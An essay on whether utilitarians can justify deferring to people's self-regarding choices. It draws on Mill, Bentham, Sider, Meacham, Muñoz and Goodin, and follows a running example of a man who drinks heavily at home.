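# Harm to oneself in utilitarian ethics: whether outsiders may judge self-regarding choices

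## The question and the argument for deference

In moral philosophy, harm to oneself is damage that a person's choices do to their own well-being. Utilitarians, who judge conduct by its effect on everyone's well-being, have written about it since the late eighteenth century, and many have concluded that other people should mostly leave such choices alone. In a simple example, Tom lives by himself, has no children or debts, and drinks most of a bottle of wine at home every evening. He does not drive afterwards and is never late for work. He has read the medical advice and can repeat it accurately, and on holiday he goes without wine for a fortnight and hardly misses it. His friend Anna believes he would sleep better and live longer if he drank half as much, and she cannot think of anyone else who would gain or lose by it. The question is whether his drinking is any of her business.

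### What utilitarians count

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter co-written by the philosopher Richard Chappell, defines utilitarianism as the view that one ought always to promote overall well-being. The chapter splits this into four claims:

- **Consequentialism:** what one ought to do depends on the value of the outcome.
- **Welfarism:** the value of an outcome depends wholly on the well-being of the individuals in it.
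- **Impartiality:** a given amount of well-being has the same value whoever enjoys it.
- **Aggregationism:** the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) set out utilitarianism in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), whose father raised him on Bentham's ideas, restated it in *Utilitarianism* as the principle that actions are right in proportion to their tendency to promote happiness. Its early followers were reformers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, they challenged class and privilege because they insisted that everyone's happiness matters equally.

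Impartiality means that my good counts exactly as much as a stranger's, though people usually hear it only as a rebuke to the selfish. Suppose that over the years the wine reduces Tom's well-being by ten units and gives him six in enjoyment. Total well-being is then four units lower, just as if he had done four units of damage to a neighbour. Bentham wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that each individual ought to abstain from every act that promises to be pernicious on the whole to the community, and added in brackets "himself included".

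So a utilitarian who takes the sum at face value has the same reason to care about the loss in Tom's flat as about any other loss, which seems to give outsiders a reason to intervene. Yet Mill, a utilitarian, wrote the best-known defence of leaving people like Tom alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), he maintained that nobody may compel an adult to do something merely because it would be better for him. In the same chapter, he declined to rely on abstract rights and called utility "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions". The question is how both claims can be true.

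Part of the answer is that Mill counted a choice as self-regarding if it affects only the chooser, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Two adults who take up boxing together are therefore making a self-regarding choice. Other-regarding harm is damage to someone else's interests without that person's consent, and Tom would cause or risk it if he drove home drunk. Mill meant "only himself" to cover direct effects, since whatever affects Tom may affect others through him. He excluded children from the whole doctrine.

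### What judging can mean

The word "judge" can mean three things here. Anna might privately think the drinking is bad for Tom (assessment), tell him so to help him (advice), or hold him guilty of a moral wrong (blame). A person can do any one of these without the others. For example, many people think a friend's habit is unwise but never mention it, and a doctor can advise a patient without blaming them.

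*Types of Utilitarianism* divides blame into an attitude of disapproval and the act of expressing it. Utilitarians treat the act like any other and recommend it only where it promotes well-being, but they may judge the attitude differently. In the chapter's hypothetical world, blaming people for a deed only makes them do it more stubbornly. Voicing disapproval even of gratuitous torture would be a mistake there, but one could still hold that the torture deserved disapproval.

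Coercion by law is different again. Here the usual term is paternalism, roughly, interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something if

1. the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
2. the other has not consented to it, and
3. the first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote the other's good.

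By this test, a state that banned wine for the sake of drinkers would be paternalistic, and so would Anna if she poured Tom's bottle down the sink or lied to him about the shop's opening hours. Some writers care only about the state's use of legal force, a concern the encyclopedia calls narrow. A broad concern also includes institutions and private people. The distinction between soft and hard paternalism matters more for Tom. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalists as those who think interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Hard paternalists would sometimes interfere even with a voluntary and informed choice. Since Tom knows the facts and can stop when he likes, a soft paternalist has no grounds for interfering with his drinking.

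Anna's private opinion and an honest remark over lunch both fail the first of the three conditions. An objection to paternalism therefore does not by itself rule out assessment or advice, and the classical utilitarians treated these questions separately. Bentham thought that a legislator who tried to stamp out drunkenness by punishment would cause a thousand times more evil than the drinking did. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* treats cases where punishment would do more harm than good as the main area left to private ethics alone. Bentham still thought drunkenness was open to criticism, and he would have let the law itself go as far as a slight censure of notorious drunkards.

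Mill put the line in a different place. A person's own good is, for Mill, a sound reason for remonstrating with him, reasoning with him or entreating him, and no reason at all for compelling him or making him suffer if he refuses. And under compulsion he included "the moral coercion of public opinion" alongside legal penalties. Advice thus falls on the permitted side, while blame, once enough people join in, starts to fall on the other side with the law. (His chapter on the limits of society's authority works out what is left for individuals to do.)

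### The argument in steps

In everyday life the case for leaving people alone tends to arrive as a rhetorical question. A writer at Econlib (2016) imagined being poor, with a life bleak in many respects, and setting aside a modest part of a small income for something that gave great pleasure, as drinking does for some people. Are the rest of us in any position to evaluate that? People say much the same about dangerous sports and about body weight. Spelled out for a utilitarian, the reasoning goes like this:

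1. Only well-being matters morally.
2. The chooser knows their own well-being best.
3. The choice touches nobody else.
4. Criticism of the choice therefore tends to do more harm than good.
5. So people should keep criticism for harm to others.

Step 2 is the best-judge principle, which its defenders say usually holds. The whole argument supports deference, which means letting a person's own judgement of their good settle the matter, even when one disagrees.

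Most of the work happens in the move to step 4, and a little arithmetic makes it easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that Anna is right and Tom would be better off drinking less. Let *q* be the chance that he changes his habits because she spoke. If he changes and she was right, he gains *B*; if he changes and she was wrong, he loses *L*. The conversation has its own cost *c*, in embarrassment and perhaps in friendship, whether or not he listens. The expected effect of speaking up is then

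*q* × [*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*] − *c*

Step 1 ensures that only well-being counts in this sum, and step 3 that only Tom's does (leaving aside Anna's share of the awkwardness). Step 2 puts *p* below one half, because Tom is more likely to be right when he and Anna disagree about his good. If the possible gain and loss are about equal, the part in square brackets is negative, and the loss from the conversation itself lowers the total further. With invented numbers, say a gain or loss of 10, a one-in-five chance that Tom listens and a loss of 1 from the conversation itself, Anna would have to be right three times in four for the total to reach zero.

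The formula covers advice and voiced blame, because both are things Anna does to Tom, but not an opinion she keeps to herself, since that changes none of his habits and does him no harm. The wording of the argument hides this limit. Deference of this kind would leave her free to think what she likes, as long as she treats his view as decisive.

Each step has its own weak point:

1. Something besides well-being might matter, such as a duty to oneself or a right to be let alone.
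2. Choosers might misjudge their own good in ways that other people can see.
3. A choice that really touches nobody else might be rare.
4. Some criticism might be welcome, cheap and effective.
5. A general tendency to do harm might still leave room for exceptions.

That last weakness is inherent in this kind of argument. Arneson distinguishes two liberal objections to paternalism. The practical objection is that a policy of allowing paternalism leaves people worse off over time than refusing it outright. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences. The argument for deference applies the practical objection to criticism, and premise 1 rules out the appeal to rights unless respecting them serves well-being. This limits what the argument can establish. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds both lines of thought in Mill and argues that the utilitarian one can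 support only a presumption against interference, never an absolute ban.

A utilitarian can still make the presumption firm. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, nearly all utilitarians distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the method people should use to decide what to do. They keep well-being as the standard but recommend familiar rules of thumb for daily life, because case-by-case calculation is slow and prone to error. "Don't criticise what harms only the chooser" could be one of those rules. Anna would then follow it without working out *p* and *q* for every friend and habit, and utilitarians would judge the rule by how well things go when people follow it.

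### Three accounts of well-being

Who knows best about Tom's well-being depends on what well-being is. Philosophers use the word for whatever is good for a person in itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts this with money, which is good only as a means to other things. Health may be part of Tom's well-being, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that it is not plausibly all of it, so Anna could be right about his liver and still misjudge what is good for him overall. Following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), most writers sort theories of well-being into three families.

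**Hedonism** holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. Tom has an advantage over Anna because he feels his own evenings and mornings, while she has to infer how they feel. The advantage is smaller for pleasures and pains twenty years away, which neither of them has felt. Mill thought some pleasures were better in quality than others, and left the ranking to people who had experienced both kinds. So someone who has known only one kind is not the best judge of which is better, even for himself.

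**Desire theories** hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. If Tom wants the wine, having it is to that extent good for him, and there is little that Anna could know better than he does. But the simplest version has trouble with cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a furious boy, forbidden to go to a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and at that moment wants to fire. Most people would say that getting what he wants would be terrible for him. Theorists respond to such cases by turning to desires about one's life as a whole, and then to informed preference, meaning what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay a monk because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. An outsider who knows those lives may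 have a better idea of what he would want if he knew them too.

**Objective list theories.** Some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If that is right, Anna may be able to see as well as Tom that his evenings alone contain very little of either, and his contentment does not settle whether those evenings are good for him. Critics find this élitist. Some defenders respond with a mixed view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them. This restores some authority to Tom's own reactions.

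The best-judge principle is therefore easiest to defend on a simple desire theory and hardest to defend on an objective-list theory. But people who accept an objective list need not support paternalism. They can put autonomy on the list, so that running one's own life is itself part of what makes it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold a highly élitist view of what makes a life good and still forbid all paternalistic interference with other people's lives. On some readings, Mill held a view close to this.

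## Whether harming only yourself can be morally wrong

Suppose Anna is right that the wine leaves Tom four units worse off, and he keeps drinking it even though he knows this. Most people would only call him foolish, but a utilitarian may have to say that he is also acting wrongly.

### The verdict of simple act utilitarianism

Act utilitarianism judges each act separately. An act is right if no alternative open to the agent would lead to a higher total of well-being, and wrong otherwise. Tom can go on drinking or stop. If he stops, his own well-being is four units higher and nobody else's changes. Stopping therefore leads to the higher total, so drinking is wrong by this test.

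Cholbi (2020), in *Must I Benefit Myself?*, gives the example of Igor, a frail old man with no family who is content to spend his days reading war histories and watching sport on television. A fire breaks out in his building, and the rescue crews order everyone to leave. Igor is able to go but stays, and the smoke kills him. Cholbi thinks few people would call his choice wrongful, though we might find it odd or imprudent. An act utilitarian has to call it wrongful, since Igor gave up a pleasant life and nobody gained by it.

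The verdict is more awkward still when somebody does gain. In a case called Parental Sacrifice, from Meacham (2022), in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, a parent can work overtime to buy a child a birthday present, but the overtime would cost the parent more well-being than the present would give the child. Say that both start at 20, the parent would lose 10 and the child would gain 6:

| Option | Parent | Child | Total |
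|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Overtime | 10 | 26 | 36 |

Overtime lowers the total by four, just as Tom's wine does, so it is wrong too. The parent has a moral duty to skip the present and spend the evenings at home.

Act utilitarianism obliges people to take a benefit for themselves whenever that would raise the total good most, although passing it up seems permissible and sometimes admirable. Cholbi calls this the compulsory self-benefit objection. Utilitarians can't easily dismiss the result as a quirk, because it follows from judging acts by their outcomes and counting everyone's good equally, the two features of the theory they tend to like best.

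The objection rests on the self-other asymmetry, the common view that people may sacrifice their own good in ways they may not sacrifice someone else's. Michael Slote drew attention to it in 1984. Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, illustrated it with two characters, Gallant and Goofus. In one case, Gallant would get five units of pleasure from a film but stays at home, which is his own business. In the other, Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use and tears it up out of spite, which seems plainly wrong. Yet in both cases Gallant misses the film, and total pleasure is five units lower than it could have been.

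Sider suspects that switching between hedonism, desire theories and objective lists won't solve the problem, because the same pair of cases will reappear on any plausible account of what is good for people. If Gallant didn't feel like going in the first case but did in the second, a utilitarian who measures well-being by satisfied desires could explain the difference without any asymmetry. Sider therefore changes the first case so that Gallant does want to see the film but stays at home anyway. His choice now seems even sillier, but still not immoral.

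### Sider's rule

The crudest repair is to leave the agent's well-being out of the sum. The parent would then be obliged to work overtime, because only the child's six units would count. Sider rejects this with a case in which I can spare you a minor inconvenience, worth 1, only by undergoing great pain, worth 20. I may do so, but surely I don't have to.

His own rule allows, but does not require, agents to ignore their own welfare. One option outranks another for an agent only if it is better in total and also better for everyone else taken together. An act is wrong only if some alternative outranks it. In Parental Sacrifice, staying at home is better in total (40 against 36), but working overtime is better for the child (26 against 20). Neither option outranks the other, so the parent may do either. Tom may also drink, because stopping would be better in total but no better for anyone else.

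Cholbi applies the rule to Igor and gets the opposite answer, that staying in the burning flat would still be wrong. This seems to misread Sider, who requires the alternative to be strictly better for other people. Igor's leaving would have made no difference to them. Gallant's evening at home is permissible on Sider's theory for the same reason.

Cholbi's other, more serious complaint is that the rule gives up impartiality and looks ad hoc. Sider accepts that his rankings don't track any independently important fact about what is good; he uses them to settle which acts are permissible. Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, went further and argued that no theory could include the asymmetry and remain recognisably act-utilitarian. Ashford (2009), in *A Response to Splawn*, argued that Sider's theory does remain so, because agents must still maximise everyone's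 welfare except their own. But Ashford agreed that the theory misses some common-sense intuitions about self and other.

A bigger problem concerns what outsiders may do. Meacham shows this by adding a manager who must approve the overtime. For the manager, "everyone else" includes both parent and child, who together have 40 units without the overtime and 36 with it. Refusing is better in total and better for others, so the manager must refuse. By the same reasoning, bank clerks would have to block the parent's payment for the present, and shopkeepers would have to refuse to sell it.

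The same reasoning applies to Tom. He may drink the wine, but it would be wrong for a shopkeeper to sell it to him unless the profit outweighed Tom's loss, and Anna would be obliged to make the bottle disappear if she could do so at no loss to herself. Sider's rule cannot serve as a basis for deference, because it permits people to neglect themselves but makes everyone around them responsible for stopping it.

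### Giving one's own good less weight

Meacham places Sider's proposal in a wider family of dual-maximizing theories. These permit an act if it produces the highest total well-being, or if it produces the highest total when the agent gives less weight, or none, to the well-being of some chosen group. Philosophers have used the second condition to let people favour their friends or themselves. To allow self-sacrifice, the chosen group is the agent alone, whose well-being gets no weight.

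On the numbers above, staying at home satisfies the first clause. Overtime satisfies the second, because 26 is the most that anyone other than the parent can get. Tom's drinking also satisfies the second clause, because none of his options is better for other people.

The trouble starts with a third option. Suppose the parent can work one week of overtime for a football or two weeks for a bicycle:

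| Option | Parent | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One week | 15 | 22 | 37 |
| Two weeks | 10 | 26 | 36 |

One week of overtime, which buys the football, yields neither the highest total nor the highest figure for the child, so it is forbidden. The parent may give a bicycle or nothing. Giving the parent's well-being an in-between weight *w* doesn't make the football permissible either. No overtime, one week and two weeks then score 20 + 20*w*, 22 + 15*w* and 26 + 10*w*, respectively. One week beats no overtime only if *w* is below 0.4, and it beats two weeks only if *w* is above 0.8.

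The philosopher Douglas Portmore has defended a verdict of this kind by arguing that the smaller sacrifice is wasteful. Here the parent would give up five units for the child to gain two, while with two weeks the parent would give up ten for the child to gain six. Meacham replies with the example of a parent who could work a week of overtime to buy the child a present, or sell a leg to send the child to college. By Portmore's reasoning, if selling the leg were the more efficient sacrifice, the parent would have to do that or make no sacrifice at all.

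Sider's original wording avoids the football problem because it compares options in pairs, and neither alternative is better than one week both in total and for the child. But it has a similar problem. Suppose the first week meant cancelling a holiday, so that the parent lost 8 and the child gained 3, while in the second week the parent lost only 2 more and the child gained another 3. Two weeks would then be better than one for the child (26 against 23) and in total (36 against 35), so on Sider's wording it would be wrong to stop after one week. On the common-sense view, people have more freedom than this to decide how much of their own good to give up.

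### Putting consent in place of the self

Meacham thinks that the contrast between self and other is irrelevant, and that the parent's sacrifice is permissible because the person who loses by it consents to it. People nearly always consent to what they do to themselves, so consent and self-regard are easy to confuse.

To separate them, Meacham adds a partner who would also lose from the overtime and is willing to. If each parent loses 10 and the child gains 6, the total falls from 60 to 46, and the total without the working parent falls from 40 to 36. Sider's rule and its dual-maximizing version both forbid the overtime. But if one parent may accept the loss for the child's sake, it is hard to see why the other may not.

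The replacement rule works as follows. For anyone who consents to an act, the agent may ignore a loss up to some chosen size, measuring the loss from the best outcome that person could have had. An act is permissible if there is some choice of sizes on which it comes out top. In the football case:

- If the parent ignores no loss, staying at home comes top with 40.
- If the parent ignores losses of up to 5, one week counts as 20 + 22 = 42, two weeks still counts as 36, and one week comes top.
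- If the parent ignores losses of any size, two weeks counts as 20 + 26 = 46 and comes top.

All three are therefore permissible. The joint sacrifice is also permissible, because it counts as 66 against 60 when we exclude both parents' losses. The manager may sign the form, and the shopkeeper may sell Tom his wine.

Meacham requires consent to be informed, competent and free from coercion. The standard of competence has to be fairly low, because if it required perfect prudence, nobody could competently agree to a loss, and the theory would reduce to ordinary utilitarianism. Meacham leaves open whether to go by what people actually agree to or what they would agree to if they met these conditions. Meacham's example is a man bleeding to death who has never encountered modern medicine and refuses the needle for a transfusion, though he would accept it if he understood what it was for. The choice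 makes no difference in the case of Tom, who knows the facts, but it could matter a great deal for someone who drank without knowing them.

Slote had already considered and rejected the appeal to consent. He argued that killing a man who irrationally asks me to kill him is worse than irrationally killing myself, though the consent seems equal. Meacham replies that irrationality severe enough to invalidate the man's consent would also exempt me from moral judgement if I suffered from it, so the two cases differ. However, Meacham admits to mixed intuitions about whether the suicide would be permissible.

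The theory has its own problems. It allows you to let someone drown, even if you could save them at no risk to yourself, as long as they give valid consent. Meacham responds that this becomes less objectionable the harder one works to make the consent believable. A utilitarian may be more troubled by the role of consent itself. The argument for deference assumes that only well-being matters, but a theory on which consent cancels a loss treats consent as mattering too.

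Meacham's rule also doesn't protect Tom from interference. It always permits producing the highest total, so Anna may pour away the wine without asking Tom if doing so would leave him better off and harm nobody. This improves on Sider's view because she no longer has a duty to pour it away, but people who believe in deference usually want more protection than that.

Two simpler repairs work less well. A utilitarian could count 36 out of a possible 40 units as good enough. But then taking four units from a child for no reason would also be good enough, and Igor would probably still fail the test because he gave up far more than a tenth of what he had. Alternatively, a utilitarian could count free choice as a good in itself. If it is worth 4 units, working overtime rises from 36 to 40, but staying at home is just as free a choice, so it rises from 40 to 44 and the gap remains. Cholbi makes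 both objections.

### Accepting the verdict and withholding the blame

A utilitarian can also leave the theory as it is. On this view, the parent and Tom both act wrongly, but only in the sense that they could have done better. Blaming them is a separate act with its own effects. Suppose a grandmother scolds the parent for working late, and the scolding hurts by 2 and changes nothing else. The total drops from 36 to 34, so the scolding is wrong by the same test as the overtime.

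This position is fairly easy to accept in Tom's case. Calling his drinking worse than the alternative only repeats what Anna already thinks, and it doesn't entitle her to reproach him. The parent's case is harder because many people admire the overtime rather than merely wanting to excuse it, and a utilitarian who takes this position has to tell them that the act they admire is wrong.

One way to soften this is to look at motives. A generous disposition does a lot of good over a lifetime, even if it sometimes leads a person to give up too much. Cholbi considers a version of the theory in which the rightness of an act depends on whether someone with the most beneficial set of motives would perform it, and grants that a community of altruists would probably be better off than a community of egoists. But generosity can't explain why Igor stays in the fire, since nobody gains by it. Cholbi also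 cites feminist writers who warn that a culture can damage women's self-respect by pressing them to put everyone else's interests first. The best motives might therefore include more self-concern than the altruistic picture suggests.

### Mill's test: does it deserve punishment?

The word "wrong" loses much of its force when wrongness is separated from blame, and Mill keeps the two together. In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, he argues that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. A duty is something that others may exact from a person "as one exacts a debt". We would like people to do many other things, and may admire them for doing these or even despise them for neglecting them, without thinking that they are bound to do them.

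If we apply this to Tom, the argument runs:

1. His drinking is wrong only if he ought to be punished for it in one of these three ways.
2. Whether people ought to be punished for a kind of conduct depends on whether punishing it promotes happiness.
3. Punishing competent adults for harming only themselves does not promote happiness.
4. So his drinking isn't wrong, however bad it is for him.

The third step comes from *On Liberty*, where Mill holds that nobody is answerable to others for duties to themselves, because holding people answerable for these would not be "for the good of mankind". He says that rashness and overindulgence, however extreme, are "not properly immoralities". They may prove a person foolish or short of self-respect, but they become moral faults only if they breach a duty to somebody else. Tom still loses four units, which makes his drinking imprudent, and Mill lists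 the remedies for imprudence separately.

This also answers the compulsory self-benefit objection. Nobody thinks the parent ought to be punished for working overtime, so the overtime isn't wrong, and staying at home isn't a duty. *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism*, an article on the chapter's background, describes Mill as separating immorality from "simple inexpediency". This distinction let him accommodate ordinary moral ideas that a strict maximiser would have to reject.

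Tom and the parent can be judged using the three departments of what Mill, in *A System of Logic*, calls the Art of Life. Morality deals with what is right, prudence or policy with what is expedient, and aesthetics with what is beautiful or noble in human conduct. Happiness is the ultimate standard for all three, so the division doesn't introduce values that compete with it. Tom has done nothing morally wrong, but he has made a prudential mistake worth four units, and someone might find drinking a bottle alone a little undignified on aesthetic grounds.

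The parent looks better by the standards of aesthetics. Mill allows that some virtuous acts reduce happiness on the particular occasion. He justifies them on the grounds that cultivating the feelings behind them leads to more happiness overall. The overtime could be such an act, one that reduces happiness but comes from a character worth having.

I doubt step 3 more than the rest, because of conscience. When Mill denies that people are answerable for self-regarding faults, he means answerable to their fellow creatures. That rules out punishment by law and opinion, but not the third kind, Tom's own guilt. If a pang of guilt hurt him by one unit but got him to stop drinking, he would still be three units better off. By Mill's own test, his drinking would then begin to look wrong. Mill could answer that ordinary regret would stop him just as well without any sense of sin, and that guilt rarely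 works so precisely. But that answer depends on guesses about psychology.

The test also makes wrongness depend on how well punishment works. In a society where shaming cured drunkards quickly and painlessly, Tom's drinking might become immoral without doing him any more damage. Mill can partly answer this objection, because by "ought to be punished" he doesn't mean that punishing the particular act would do more good than harm. There may be good reasons not to force someone to do a duty, even if he would have no right to complain if others did. But the test is hard to reconcile with his formula that actions are right in proportion as they promote happiness, which implies that Tom's drinking is already at least somewhat wrong.

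### Duties owed to oneself

If a duty is like a debt, you might owe one to yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* separates this idea from the much less controversial one that people can have obligations *about* themselves, such as looking after their health so that they can care for their family. Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* gives the example of promising a friend not to smoke this week, even in private. You owe it to your friend to keep that promise, even though it concerns your own lungs.

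In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that you can't. His argument has three premises:

1. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you.
2. Anyone who has a right against you can give it up, and so release you from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

If Tom owes it to himself to drink less, he has a right against himself. By the second premise, he can give up that right and so release himself from the duty, which the third premise rules out. The third premise is intuitive, since a duty that I can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient doesn't seem to be much of a duty. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself.

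Most of his critics have argued that a duty need not be one that someone can release us from. The most popular version, inspired by Kant, holds that duties to oneself are a special kind that nobody can enforce or waive, and that they require us to act from the right motives. Muñoz objects that duties are what others may demand of us, much as Mill thought, and that an unenforceable "duty" to value oneself is closer to good advice.

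Other critics divide the person into parts, so that one part of Tom owes something to another. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, replies that a person has interests beyond those of any single part. Daniel Kading pointed to promises that still bind after the person who received them has died, since the dead can't release anyone. But few of the things people supposedly owe themselves resemble such promises. Paul Schofield has argued that nobody can consent now on behalf of their later self, which bears on how far outsiders should defer to a person's choices.

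Muñoz disputes the third premise instead. Students who enrol in a class are obliged to attend until they sign a form to drop out. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign who can repeal any law at will is already free of all laws, but G. A. Cohen answered that a law applies to the sovereign until he repeals it. Muñoz extends Cohen's point to morality, arguing that people who can release themselves from an obligation are still bound by it until they do.

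He also rejects the principle that anything we may make permissible is already permissible, from which Singer's premise would follow. Suppose I may ask my neighbour Carol to lend me her bike, and may ride it if she agrees. It doesn't follow that I may take it without asking.

A better objection is that duties are supposed to give us reasons, and it is hard to see what reason a duty gives me if I can waive it at will. Muñoz accepts this but denies that it matters. Suppose I have promised you a lift from the airport, and I know you would happily release me if I rang. I still owe you the lift, but the promise gives me no reason to drive there, only a reason not to leave you stranded without ringing. Muñoz's general principle is that a reason against doing something must keep its force even if I do it. A duty to myself that I can waive gives me no such reason, because deciding to act against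 it amounts to consenting, and consent removes the duty.

This view preserves duties to oneself but gives Anna very little ground for criticizing Tom. If Tom owes it to himself to drink less, he releases himself from that duty when he decides to open the bottle, so she can't accuse him of breaching it. A stricter condition that Muñoz mentions elsewhere in the paper might help her more. Under it, release seems to require taking the choice seriously and having fairly decent reasons. People who wreck their health without a thought might not meet this condition, but Tom probably does, since he has read the medical advice and likes his wine.

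Muñoz also allows that some duties to other people may be too important for consent to cancel, such as the duty not to torture a willing person for fun. There could be a matching duty not to do gross and pointless harm to oneself, which Igor might have violated. But Muñoz offers no theory of why consent should fail in such cases, and without one it is difficult to say which self-inflicted harms would violate this duty.

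A strict act utilitarian could stay out of this dispute. On that theory, Tom's duty to produce the most well-being isn't owed to anyone in particular, so nobody can waive it, including Tom. Cholbi thinks this is the real source of the compulsory self-benefit objection. We ordinarily excuse Igor because we treat his good as his to leave out of account, not because we have weighed his reasons and found them good enough. An officer's order similarly removes certain considerations from a soldier's deliberations. Meacham adds a consent rule to utilitarianism that gives people something like that authority. Mill adds nothing to the theory and argues instead that people's lives go better when others treat them as having this authority. Whether they do depends heavily on how well people judge their own good.

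## Why each person is thought to judge their own good best

Anna has reason to defer to Tom about his own good if he judges it better than she does, even if he doesn't judge it well. According to the best-judge principle, people usually judge their own good better than outsiders do. Utilitarians have defended this principle mainly on the grounds that people have a stronger motive than outsiders to get the answer right, and better information.

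### Mill and Bentham on who knows more

Mill gives two reasons in *On Liberty*. First, nobody has as much at stake in a person's well-being as that person, and society's interest in them as an individual is "fractional, and altogether indirect". Second, he thinks that even the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances that immeasurably surpass anyone else's.

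Mill's argument requires Tom to have both the motive and the information to judge his own good, but a person can have one without the other. A patient waiting for an operation has the most at stake but understands the operation far less well than the surgeon does. Tom knows how he feels each morning but may never have bothered to compare the mornings after wine with the others.

Mill also allows an exception to the argument from interest for "cases of strong personal attachment". A parent or close friend may care about Tom's good nearly as much as he does. Mill makes no such exception to the argument from knowledge, although someone who has lived with a person for twenty years often notices things that the person has missed about themselves. His case is therefore stronger against strangers and governments than against Anna.

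Mill adds that outsiders who overrule someone have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are as likely as not to be misapplied to the individual. Anna may be right that most people who drink as much as Tom does sleep badly, but he could be an exception. Mill offers no evidence for "as likely as not", though, and it seems too pessimistic. If nine in ten heavy drinkers sleep badly and Anna knows nothing else about Tom, she should be fairly confident that he does too.

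The philosopher Jonathan Riley calls this Mill's provisional epistemic argument. On Riley's reading, competent people are the best judges of their own good *as they conceive it*, provided they have the relevant information that is readily available to the public. Other people may need to supply that information through advice or warnings. Tom meets the condition because he has read the medical advice.

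Bentham had already answered the complaint that people know too little of themselves. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he grants the point but asks, "is it so certain that the legislator must know more?" A legislator knows nothing about particular individuals, so he cannot usefully decide matters that depend on their circumstances. At most, he can judge the "broad lines of conduct" that everyone, or some very large class of people, may engage in. Even there, Bentham thinks the legislator's interference will usually be open to dispute.

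Bentham gives the example of Louis XIV, who overlooked this when he used force to convert heretics. Bentham imagines the king reasoning that his subjects' mistaken beliefs were about to send them into eternal fire, and that kindness required him to drag them back. The king believed he was free of such mistakes because he had consulted the enlightened men around him. Bentham traces the cruelty to "pure sympathy and loving-kindness" combined with a ruler's confidence that he could not be wrong.

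Health officials now know far more about broad lines of conduct than any eighteenth-century legislator did, and they may know more than Tom about what a bottle a night does to people over twenty years. But Wilkinson (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism* that, except for smoking, we lack the evidence to show that unhealthy choices are mistaken enough to justify the measures taken against them. Figures on liver disease can show that Tom's drinking is unhealthy, but to show that it is a mistake, someone would also have to know how much he gets out of the wine and how he would trade it against extra years of life.

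### Goodin's four versions

Mill and Bentham treat the principle as a claim about who is more likely to be right, but people often mean something stronger. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin separates four versions, rejects three of them, and accepts a modest form of the fourth.

On the strongest version of this view, Tom is the *only* judge of his own good. His interests are whatever he says they are, and Anna can only predict what he will say. Defenders of this version usually appeal to each person's privileged access to their own mind. They argue that nobody else can feel Tom's feelings, so nobody else can know what is good for him.

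Goodin doesn't dispute the privileged access here. His objection is that a person's interests aren't the same thing as their mental states, and that other people must be able to judge them to some extent in order to understand talk about them at all:

1. People tell others about their interests in order to influence what those others do.
2. A statement can guide people only if they understand it.
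3. To understand a claim about someone's interests, a listener has to see why the thing matters to them.
4. A listener who sees why it matters is already judging, well or badly, whether it is in their interests.

The third step depends on a difference between demands and claims. If Tom says "I want some wine", Anna knows enough to fetch it. If he says that having wine in the evening is in his interests, he is offering a justification, and she has to relate it to something she recognises, such as her own need to unwind after work. If she could know his interests only by experiencing his thoughts and feelings herself, his telling her about them wouldn't help, because a report wouldn't give her that experience.

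Goodin then argues that Anna could have taken the steps she uses to make sense of Tom's claim before he made it. For example, people who know how much hiking matters to the philosopher Jack Smart can work out, before he says so, that easy access to open country is in his interests.

This last move is less convincing than the others. It is often easier to follow an explanation than to come up with it, as with the answer to a crossword clue. The hiking example also favours Goodin's argument, because friends can see how often a man goes for walks, but they can't see how much Tom enjoys his third glass. Still, Goodin only needs to show that outsiders have some ability to judge, and he accepts that the person concerned may be right more often than they are.

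According to the *sole-liability* version, other people may be able to judge Tom's interests, perhaps better than he can, but he should decide because he alone will suffer if he gets it wrong. Goodin agrees, for a related reason, that outsiders should leave some decisions alone. John Locke argued that forcing people to worship the true God wouldn't save them, because only sincere belief could. Similarly, a friendship is unlikely to survive if you made up only because your lawyer recommended it. In such cases people benefit only if they see the point themselves, whereas drinking less would help Tom's liver whatever he thought about it.

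Goodin also doubts that people are usually the only ones to suffer from their mistakes. A driver who misjudges the gap while overtaking a tractor may kill the people in the oncoming car. Defenders of the principle can restrict it to cases where nobody else would suffer, but then they have to work out everyone's interests before they can tell whether it applies. Someone other than the chooser would have to do much of that judging.

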